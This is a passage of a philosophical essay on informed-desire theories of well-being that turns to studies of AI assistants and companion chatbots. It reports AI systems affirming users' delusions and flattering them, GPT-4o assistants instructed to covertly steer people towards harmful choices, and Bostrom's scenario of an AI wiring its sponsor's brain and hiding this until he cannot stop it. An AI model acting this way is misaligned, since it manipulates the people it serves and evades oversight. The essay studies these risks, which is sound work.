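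Loeb thought that full-information theories appeal to us because they seem to capture two intuitions. Roughly, what is good for us should be able to motivate us, but we can be mistaken about what it is. He argued that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. As the imagined advisor gains knowledge, he becomes less like the person he is advising.

Railton's second-order question partly answers this, because the advisor does not simply recommend his own tastes. But Railton admitted that an advisor may be unable to set his own desires aside completely. He compared this to how a survey question can change the preference it is meant to measure, and recommended caution in saying what people's interests are.

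Sobel's later article gives a simpler reason to listen. When we visit a new town, we ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be strange to reject their advice because it might give us a desire we do not yet have. Similarly, if you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, that already connects it to you. The comparison is convincing for tastes a person could easily acquire, but less so for Rosati's woman, who would have to become someone else before she cared about the advice.

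Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's question is unclear as it stands. An advisor might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of toil for the actual person, out of spite. We can't just stipulate that he is benevolent, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone, and that is what we are trying to define. Shemmer therefore looks for some other limit on what the advisor may want, and considers four readings:

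| What the advisor wants | Shemmer's objection |
|---|---|
| The person to have a new desire now | It would be a sudden mental leap, unconnected to anything the person knew or wanted |
| The person to have it once he has all the advisor's information | He would then be the same as the advisor, and what suits the advisor may not suit him |
| The person to have it after learning that the advisor wants him to | We still do not know what standards the advisor should apply |
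| The person to have it, provided that it would be reasonable for him to accept the advice | Some things that seem good for the person no longer count |

Shemmer thinks that only the last reading is coherent. On this reading, the advisor has to be able to justify the advice to the person, or to someone the person could reasonably trust. This is easy if a man is about to drink a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin, because the advisor can point to evidence and the man does not want to die. But suppose he is in the mood for an action film, goes to a good one, and hates it, when he would have loved a drama. Shemmer argues that nothing anyone could have told him beforehand would have justified switching, so the theory can't explain why the drama would have been better for him. We have to give up either the theory or the judgement that the drama would have been better.

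The choice may be less stark. A friend who had often predicted the man's reactions correctly could have given him a good reason to try the drama, much as Sobel's locals give visitors a good reason to try a restaurant. Shemmer would object that this assumes a standing desire for enjoyment, which a desire theory is supposed to explain. But most people want to enjoy the films they see, and a desire theorist can appeal to that as readily as to a wish not to die.

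### If desires create value, why correct them?

David Enoch raises a more fundamental objection. He argues that desire theorists lack the usual reason for correcting a person's desires. You have a reason to put a fresh battery in your watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and you would not have this reason to change the battery. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, the natural view is that her present desires settle what is good for her. Theorists who correct those desires first, because the results look more sensible, seem to believe that what is good for her is independent of her desires, which merely track it.

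Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour you like best, a researcher might have you clean your palate between samples, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. She does this so that you respond to the flavours as they are, and she needs no opinion about which one you ought to prefer. Similarly, a desire theorist gives people information so that their desires are for the real option rather than a false picture of it. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, for example, wants a marriage that is not available.

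This is a good answer for Town C, where a resident's wish to see her companions depends on a false picture of them. Sobel also argues that nobody trying to rig the results would choose a fully informed person as the standard, because it is so hard to know what such a person would want. This is less persuasive, because if nobody can check what the standard implies, people can easily claim that it supports the results they prefer.

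Railton's own version partly avoids the objection. He held that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. Enoch could reply that Lonnie-Plus then only indicates what is good for Lonnie, as a watch with a good battery indicates the time, and that we still need to know why those facts make something good for him.

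Enoch concedes that his objection is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel says that Brandt and Railton both presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

### Settling for less information

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects the requirement of complete information and unlimited cognitive ability, which he considers untenable. He counts preferences that people can form when they have accurate information about their options and judge them carefully. The preferences must also be reasonably consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Both requirements come in degrees, and how much information is enough can depend on the choice.

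Some economists object that there is no reason to believe everyone has an inner, perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences. Fumagalli replies that we do not need one, and describes a method from the economists Bernheim and Rangel. In this method, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. We ignore choices that depend on a demonstrable mistake about the options. If her choices vary with circumstances that have no bearing on her welfare, such as the wording of a question on a form, we treat which option is better for her as indeterminate.

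The method also allows a reply to Velleman, who objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways. We could tell a resident of Town D about a more interesting job with a page of figures or with a film of someone enjoying it. Both could be accurate and vivid, yet they might leave him with different desires. Suppose he would give up to £200 a month in pay for the job after reading the figures, and up to £500 after watching the film. Then the job is better for him if it pays £100 a month less than his present one, and worse if it pays £600 less. If it pays £300 less, the answer is indeterminate. This is a sensible way to handle small differences, but if the two amounts were £10 and £5,000, the method would tell us very little.

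Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson accept that informed preferences can be evidence of what is good for people, but deny that well-being consists in satisfying them. They argue that people's preferences are a reliable guide if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. Fumagalli replies that we would often need a theory of well-being to tell whether preferences are a reliable guide.

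But his own main argument supports their view at least as well as his. He points out that people with false beliefs often fail to achieve their aims, and that people with inconsistent preferences can suffer a guaranteed loss. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with. These are good reasons to trust informed and consistent preferences more than others, but they do not show that satisfying such preferences is what makes a life go well.

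### The well-conditioned person

Manipulation does not always work by planting false beliefs, so correcting beliefs doesn't always undo it. Brandt saw that some desires may survive any amount of information because people learned them so firmly when young, and he accepted that these desires were rational by his definition. Huxley's Deltas, who are conditioned as babies to hate books, are an extreme case. We could show an adult Delta what readers enjoy and tell him about the siren and electric shocks used to condition him, and he might still hate books. His hatred would then be rational by Brandt's definition. The more thorough the conditioning, the more likely the resulting desires are to pass Brandt's test.

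Sennett suggests instead classifying a desire as irrational if facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. The Delta's hatred of books would then count as non-rational instead of rational. But a mother's love for her child and a liking for sweet food may also be unaffected by information, so the new category does not separate conditioned desires from desires like these.

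Railton recognised that a culture can instil wants that conflict with people's interests. His theory can explain the conflict if the wants make people ill or miserable, as the milk did to Lonnie. But what is good for Lonnie depends partly on his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so a conditioner who permanently changes a person's tastes and that ability also changes what is good for the person. If a Delta can no longer learn to enjoy reading, his advisor has little reason to want him to try.

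This conclusion is not absurd. For Railton, what is good for a person depends on the facts about him at a particular time, so his defenders can follow Terlazzo and say that the conditioning harmed the baby even if avoiding books is now best for the adult. But a fully informed version of the baby would have very few desires to start from.

Shemmer's reading makes the problem worse. He imagines a man with a deep hatred of gay people, whose informed self loses this prejudice after two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. The informed self wants the actual man to change too, but the actual man would conclude that isolation had driven his other self mad and see no reason to accept the advice. So on this reading, losing his prejudice would not be good for him. A persuader could exploit this by teaching people to distrust anyone who disagrees with the persuader, although Shemmer's test depends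 on whom they could reasonably trust, not whom they do trust.

Fumagalli lists adaptation among the reasons for distrusting people's actual preferences, but neither of his two requirements concerns how preferences arose. The 60 residents of Town D whose values changed can be well informed and perfectly consistent. If they now always turn down an ambitious job, Bernheim and Rangel's method implies that the modest life is better for them. We could avoid this conclusion by also counting the choices they made before the speeches and treating the persuasion as irrelevant to their welfare, like the wording on a form. But their choices would then conflict, and the method would give no definite answer.

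A natural fix is to count a desire only if it would survive full information and did not come from manipulation. Suppose one of the historical accounts of autonomy gave us a reliable way to tell which desires came from manipulation. The approval of the 60 would no longer count, and we could ask instead what they would want if they were fully informed and still had their old ambitions. For the Delta, we have nothing to put in place of the desires we exclude. If we exclude only his hatred of books, his advisor still has to judge by other desires that the state also instilled.

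The extra condition also needs a justification. Sobel wants people to be informed so that they desire the option as it really is, but a conditioned desire can be completely accurate about its object. A desire theorist cannot exclude such a desire on the ground that its object is bad for the person, because that would assume a good that does not depend on desire, as Enoch suspected. Requiring that a person's good suit him may not help, because a skilful conditioner produces people who feel that their lives suit them very well.

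Excluding conditioned desires completely would also go too far. It would imply that a Delta gains nothing from playing the sports he loves, and that taking them away would not deprive him of anything he wants in the sense that counts.

The condition is more plausible as a rule about evidence. If we know that someone instilled a desire by bypassing a person's reasoning, the fact that the desire would survive full information is little evidence that its object is good for him. Under this rule, as under Williams's principle about rulers, a conditioner can't cite approval that he produced, but how well the person's life is going remains an open question. In Town D, we can still consult the desires that people had before the speeches. But anyone who thinks a Delta is doing badly will have to appeal to something other than the Delta's desires, such as the knowledge he lacks.

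## Studies of people who use AI systems

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's approval, so an assistant can do well in training by influencing the people who judge it as well as by helping them. Researchers have begun to check whether real users approve of answers that may leave them worse off. They measure approval by users' ratings of conversations, their preferences between assistants, or whether they keep coming back. These measures are different from satisfaction with one's life. For example, a man can be very pleased with a chatbot's advice while he is miserable in his marriage, and he may resent advice that would have saved the marriage.

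### What Claude's users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when those are not her priorities, or draft a public comment that misstates her position and that she sends without checking.

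It is seldom clear from a transcript what a user really values. The researchers therefore had a Claude model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user as none, mild, moderate or severe. They looked separately for signs that disempowerment had happened.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information |
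| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

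These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case could often be rated as severe. The researchers studied only one company's assistant and looked at each conversation in isolation.

Claude usually confirmed false beliefs that users brought to it, and rarely invented them. For example, a user might already suspect that relatives and intelligence agencies were working together to stalk him. Claude would agree emphatically, and he would build on the answer and ask for more confirmation. Users also asked for verdicts on their partners and for messages they could send word for word. These cases differ from the dean's secret brainwashing of Beth because nobody had a hidden plan for these users, and most of them asked for what they got.

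To see whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across topics.

The ratings differed more when there were signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had made a value judgement or acted in a way that seemed to betray their own values. The low ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the regret that users expressed. The high ratings are more informative. People who have come to believe a falsehood have no reason to complain about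 it, so their approval can't be used to detect the problem.

### Regret, and the wish to be told what to do

In the December sample, about 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent (roughly 270) showed signs that the user had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and came back to write "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, although some had lost money or ended relationships because of those beliefs. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

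These regrets are closer to informed approval than a thumbs-up is, because the person has seen what happened next. But regret can also mislead. Messaging an estranged brother may be a sensible risk that happens to fail, and the sender may then blame the wording when no wording would have worked.

The higher ratings could also arise because users choose whether to leave one. Suppose 60 per cent of users are pleased with their conversation, whether or not it is potentially disempowering. In ordinary conversations, 10 per cent of users leave a rating, pleased or not, so 100 conversations produce 6 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 60 per cent positive. In potentially disempowering conversations, pleased users are so grateful that 20 per cent of them leave a rating, while other users still do so at 10 per cent. Then 100 conversations produce 12 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 75 per cent positive,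 although no more users were pleased.

The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025, but this may reflect a change in which conversations users rate. As assistants make fewer obvious mistakes, users have fewer mistakes to mark down, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of those rated.

Even if the ratings reflect what all users feel, they may not be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a robust desire to defer. Patients often let doctors decide, and are often right to. If a woman has thought about it and would rather let an assistant write her difficult emails, a desire theorist could say that she is getting what she wants. Her thumbs-up can't show whether she has thought about it. Researchers would have to ask her at another time, and preferably ask someone who has tried both writing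 such emails and leaving them to an assistant.

High ratings matter more if training on them changes how assistants behave. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The scores serve as rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented conversations, selected as likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches of these answers. If the model tended to score disempowering answers higher, they would have been picked more often as the batches grew.

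The share of winning answers that were disempowering barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, since users' ratings alone might have led us to expect a rise. But the preference model didn't discourage such answers either, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The test could also have missed a modest effect, because the program that classified the answers sometimes treated identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added something like "but you know best".

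### People who use chatbots for company

Researchers can also look for a gap between approval and well-being by asking people how they are doing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. Respondents answered six questions about well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. Only 12 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with one.

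People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions or from their chat histories. Together, the factors in the main analysis explained about 14 per cent of the variation in well-being.

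The gap was wider among heavy users. Among people with other main reasons for using chatbots, well-being rose by 0.30 for each step up in intensity. Among companionship-seekers, it barely changed (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Heavy companionship-seekers were therefore no worse off than light ones, but they lacked the higher well-being that went with heavy use in everyone else. These coefficients don't support the simple conclusion that a companion does more harm the more a person talks to it. The gap also did not reliably widen with intensity when the researchers used descriptions or chat histories to identify companionship.

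Among people seeking companionship from chatbots, intensity of use was almost unrelated to how well they said they were doing. This is still relevant to approval, because the measure of intensity reflected how proud people were of using chatbots as well as how far they had built them into their daily routines.

The study cannot establish why companionship-seekers were doing worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for company from a chatbot. People with fewer close friends were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and having few friends was strongly associated with low well-being. When the researchers controlled for the size of people's social networks, the coefficient for companionship was −0.22, less than half its previous size. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the second analysis left out intensity, but they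 suggest that loneliness explains part of the gap. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the study's publication in a Nature journal, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than this evidence does.

Researchers also tested the more hopeful idea that chatbots make up for a lack of friends. If they did, having few friends should have mattered less to people who used chatbots for companionship, but it mattered about as much to them as to people who didn't.

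A larger survey in Japan found the opposite association. Raymond (2026), in *AIコンパニオン利用者は幸福感が高い傾向 孤独な人ほど効果大か*, describes a Chiba University survey of 14,721 adults in January 2025. Users of AI companions reported slightly higher life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose than non-users, and the association was stronger among lonelier people. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching and summarising showed no clear difference.

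The two surveys may not conflict. The Japanese researchers compared companion users with the rest of the population, while Zhang and colleagues compared people who used the same service for different reasons. But people answered each survey only once, so either association could arise because happier or unhappier people choose to use companions.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) criticises earlier interview studies for relying on users' memories, and uses Reddit posts instead. It followed nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a chatbot that people treat as a friend or partner, from a year before they started using it until a year after. According to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, the users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But people interviewed for the study said they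 had turned to the chatbot when they were lonely, bereaved or going through a break-up. A recently bereaved person would probably write sadder posts over the following year even without Replika.

PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes another study that tracked people over time. The researchers concluded that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. In a separate analysis, however, people who used chatbots more did not go on to feel less socially connected, and the researchers urged caution because their work was exploratory.

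An average can also hide opposite effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposed that the same system strengthens whatever emotional state a user brings to it, for better or worse. Interviews cannot establish that the companion causes this, but if it does, that would help explain why surveys of different groups disagree.

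### Do companion users know what they have?

Satisfaction with an AI companion raises the same question as Town C, whether affection has to be real to do a person good. Many users are not deceived in any ordinary way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reprints a post by a Replika user who wrote that he knew he was talking to a program. But he still worried about what would happen to his companion if he stopped, and wanted to be sure she would be all right.

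If he wants only warm conversation, he has what he wants, as Victor does. But if he wants someone to care about him in return, knowing about the software does not fulfil that desire. His worry suggests that he is not sure which desire he has. Sharma and colleagues found a similar attitude in the conversations where users were most strongly attached to Claude. In over half of these, users insisted that the relationship was real and not role-play.

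Survey scores cannot resolve whether manipulated or engineered satisfaction counts as flourishing. Zhang and colleagues asked people whether they felt lonely and whether they felt supported, and a perfectly convincing AI companion would improve those answers whether or not it cared about them.

### Experiments with manipulative and flattering assistants

Surveys don't show whether AI changed people or attracted certain kinds of people. Randomly assigning people to assistants avoids this problem. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant faced either three imaginary purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each scenario, participants rated four options, exchanged at least ten turns with an assistant, and rated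 the options again. One option was the best, and the other three were harmful in different ways.

The assistants all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different instructions. The neutral assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
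|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases:** moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Purchases:** thought the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| **Emotional problems:** moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional problems:** thought the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets.

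Approval failed most clearly in the emotional problems. The assistant with a hidden aim moved people to harmful options about three times as often as the neutral one, yet almost exactly the same share of people thought it helpful, so a developer who looked only at those ratings could not have told the two apart. For purchases, the ratings fell, and some participants mentioned unprompted that the assistant seemed to have a motive of its own. The tactics made little difference to what people chose but lowered the ratings, perhaps because heavy-handed charm is easier to spot.

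The researchers defined harm differently for purchases and emotional problems. For purchases, the best option met the needs and budget stated in the scenario, so moving away from it meant getting less of what the imagined buyer wanted. For emotional problems, the researchers relied on studies linking coping strategies to depression and anxiety. For example, they counted venting without reflection as harmful, which is probably right on average but may be wrong for a particular person and a particular quarrel.

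The choices were also imaginary. Nobody paid for the overpriced fitness tracker or lost the friend, so participants had less reason to be careful and no chance to find out that the advice was bad. The experiment shows that people can approve of an assistant that is steering them badly, but it did not measure how long their approval would last.

Sabour and colleagues had to instruct their assistants to manipulate people, but flattery is a more ordinary danger because it may develop without anyone planning it if people reward it. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users or affirms them without good reason. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies by Myra Cheng and her colleagues. One found that AI models endorse users' questionable accounts of events far more often than other people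 do. Another found that flattering models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others. Sharma and colleagues add that people in real conflicts who had consulted a flattering model were less willing to repair the relationship.

These effects would be hard to find in the user's own ratings, since much of the harm falls on someone else. If an assistant assures a man that he was right to shout at his sister, he may feel better and rate the assistant highly, while she goes without an apology. The reassurance may also harm him if he wants to be on good terms with her.

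*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants, of how flattery from AI affects people's close relationships. In one, people from a nationally representative American sample used an AI system for three weeks. Those who talked to flattering AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of AI, a majority chose the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice.

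This is better evidence than the surveys of companion users that an approved assistant can make part of life feel worse. A flattering assistant may raise what people expect from their friends, who get tired, disagree and have problems of their own. People could then be disappointed by friendships that are as good as before. This would be the reverse of Town D, where people's wants were lowered.

Even a hedonist has reason to worry about this result, because it concerns how people feel. But a hedonist would have to weigh the loss of satisfaction with human contact against the pleasure of feeling understood. People could feel better overall while getting less satisfaction from human contact, and three weeks may be too short to see where either levels off.

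Not everyone enjoys flattery. OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its assistant overly flattering, and Anderson and colleagues note that users complained about the excessive praise, then complained again when the assistant became cold. Users who recognise flattery can object to it, so approval has some use as a signal, especially for detecting faults that people can see.

### Satisfaction with life over weeks and months

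The randomised evidence so far suggests that AI advice does little to change how satisfied people are with their lives in general. If it had made them more satisfied, the studies might have found something closer to Towns B, C and D. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took an assistant's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. Sharma and colleagues report that this trial, and another by Kirk and colleagues on sustained relationships with AI, found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. A null result can hide small gains, and an assistant could still help people in ways that a well-being questionnaire misses. But people's willingness to follow advice was evidently a poor guide to whether it would make them feel better.

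Anthropic's own survey also found stability. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. About 70 per cent of the first group said their lives were going well or very well, a share similar to that of the general public. Time spent with Claude was almost unrelated to well-being. Users who felt in control of their use tended to be doing better than those who felt resigned to it, although people whose lives are going well may feel more in control of everything.

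Over the six months, average life satisfaction did not change significantly, but people's sense of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline.

HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* adds that over the same period, from spring to September, flattering answers fell from 8 to 1 per cent of women's conversations and from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent of men's. If flattery had been sustaining users' satisfaction with their lives, we might expect satisfaction to have fallen too. But most conversations had not been flattering to begin with, and only 28 per cent of the original participants completed the second survey. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so we cannot know from it how satisfied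 participants would have been without Claude.

A trial that compares users with non-users can miss effects on a whole society, because one person's use can also affect other people. Suppose an AI companion raises its user's life satisfaction by 0.5 points but makes the user less available, which lowers the satisfaction of each of ten friends by 0.1 points. A trial that gives companions to a few scattered people will find that they are 0.5 points better off than the control group. If everyone in town gets one, each resident gains 0.5 points and loses 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, ending up 0.5 points worse off. Companions could also benefit users' friends, if they taught users to be better company. To measure these effects, researchers would have to give companions to some whole communities and not others, then follow everyone in both groups.

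None of the assistants in these studies made a population lastingly content. People approved of some assistants even as their own choices got worse, and of flattering ones even as they became less satisfied with human company. Training an assistant to please people in each conversation might therefore make them fond of it without making them happier with their lives. A survey of life satisfaction could reveal that failure even if users' ratings did not, but it would be much less useful if the assistant had also learned to make people satisfied with their lives.

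## Judging outcomes shaped by AI

Suppose a single AI system brought the average rating to 9 in all four towns. In Town A, it helped residents find better work and make closer friends. In Town B, it designed the drug and recommended it. In Town C, it softened every message neighbours sent each other, until people believed they were well liked. In Town D, it talked residents out of ambitions they had not achieved.

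Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI makes people's choices weaker evidence of what benefits them, because it recommends, persuades and changes the options they face. A system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

### Six ways of judging the towns

To judge whether the AI has made residents better off, we could take their present approval at face value or ask someone else. The table gives the answers we might expect. As before, 40 of Town D's 100 residents gave up their ambitions because of a false claim, and the other 60 did so because months of persuasion changed what they care about.

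| Who or what decides | Town A (better lives) | Town B (drug) | Town C (false beliefs) | Town D (lowered wants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents as they are now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residents as they were before, given an accurate picture of the town | Yes | Only if they would have chosen the drug | No, if they wanted real regard | No |
| Residents now, after learning what the AI did | Yes | Yes while on the drug, unclear off it | Mostly no | No for the 40, yes for the 60 |
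| Residents' ideal advisors | Yes | Depends what else residents want | No, if residents want real regard | No for the 40, probably yes for the 60 |
| People the AI never influenced | Yes | Depends on their own values | Probably no | Depends on their own values |
| An objective list | Yes | Only in pleasure, if that is on the list | No, if deception outweighs the pleasure | Depends what residents gave up |

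All six methods favour Town A. This agreement is good evidence because the AI could have manufactured the residents' present approval, but not the judgement of people it never influenced.

The problem in Town C is a fact that residents don't know, so most methods that take this fact into account reveal the problem. They don't reveal it for residents like Victor, who want only a convincing show of affection.

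In Town B, the drug may affect how residents judge anything they learn, but before the drug they had never felt its effects. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people who dismiss engineered pleasure might easily change their minds if they sampled it. We would then need to know whether they had learned something from the experience or whether it had only altered their judgement. The best judge may be someone who remembers the pleasure clearly but no longer feels it.

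The 60 residents of Town D are the hardest to judge. Advisors approve of the residents' modest lives if they start from what the residents want now, but not if they start from the residents' old ambitions. More information won't settle the dispute, because all the advisors already know everything.

Asking outsiders doesn't settle the question either, since a visiting entrepreneur and a visiting monk would probably disagree about Town D. Bostrom raised a similar difficulty about AI companions. People who grew up without them tend to think time with real people is better, but a generation raised with them might see that preference as a hang-up. He thought it very hard to form an opinion that reflects more than one's own upbringing.

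If an AI has influenced people since birth, they have no earlier opinions to consult, and if everybody uses the same system, there are no outsiders to ask either.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes using the informed wishes of all humanity to set the goal of an AI far more powerful than its programmers. Yudkowsky did not trust anyone, including himself, to write down the right moral principles. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed.

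In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve is a danger to others, but Fred actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his decision, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants in the relevant sense.

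Yudkowsky used three rough measures to decide how much weight an extrapolated wish deserves. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. A clear, strong wish shared by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying all of it. He added that rules like these might not belong in the first version of the system.

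This proposal is a goal for a machine, not a definition of well-being, so Enoch's question about why a desire theorist would correct desires at all is less of a problem for it. Yudkowsky wrote that the result would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Someone who believes that things are good or bad regardless of what we want could still use humanity's informed wishes as the best available guide.

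Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply here too. If no single advisor can appreciate every life that one person might lead, predicting the wishes of billions of people who influence one another looks even harder. Defenders can answer that the AI doesn't have to rank every life. Yudkowsky expected humanity to want emergency help, with people still deciding their own futures, and he wanted the AI to leave options open wherever its predictions diverged. People can agree that they want to survive an epidemic without settling whether a scholar's life is better than an athlete's. Defenders can give a similar answer to Railton's worry that the order in which someone learns things might change what he ends up wanting. If it did, the AI's predictions would diverge, and the AI would hold back.

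The answer works for epidemics but not for Town D. There we want to know whether a modest life is as good as an ambitious one, and we cannot learn that from a system that does not rank such lives.

People might also not agree on anything, even if their wishes were informed. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility and said the AI should then shut down safely instead of forcing an answer. He hoped for agreement because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. He would let programmers try other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but no more than about three, so that they could not keep searching until they found a result they liked.

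Conditioning is a more serious problem, because the extrapolation has to start from people as they are. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in infants. Extrapolated alone, a six-month-old's mind may contain nothing that would lead it to want to become an adult human. He relied on everyone else's wishes to protect the child. Other people's wishes could likewise protect Huxley's Delta babies from the electrified floor, but only if those people had not been conditioned themselves. In the World State, an AI that faithfully extrapolated the citizens' wishes might well endorse the nursery.

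The timing of the AI's starting point therefore matters. Yudkowsky would start from the people alive when the system is first switched on, before it can change them. A system built today would start from people whom earlier AI systems have advised, though advice is a much weaker influence than the conditioning in Huxley's nurseries.

### Meeting a goal by changing people

An AI might change people because this is the easiest way to achieve its goal. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, making money and being good company. When it becomes intelligent enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor could still stop it, the AI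 might hide this discovery until he no longer could.

More careful wording may not help. IEET, a technology think tank, recounts another of Bostrom's examples, in which an AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

The AI could change what people value, as it did with the 60 residents of Town D, so that they would still approve after learning all the facts. It would then succeed under a test of informed approval, which a critic might suggest in place of happiness.

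Bostrom's examples show that a system rewarded for what people feel or approve of can succeed either by improving their circumstances or by altering their reactions. The examples assume a powerful AI that pursues its goal exactly as written, and they don't show how likely anyone is to build one.

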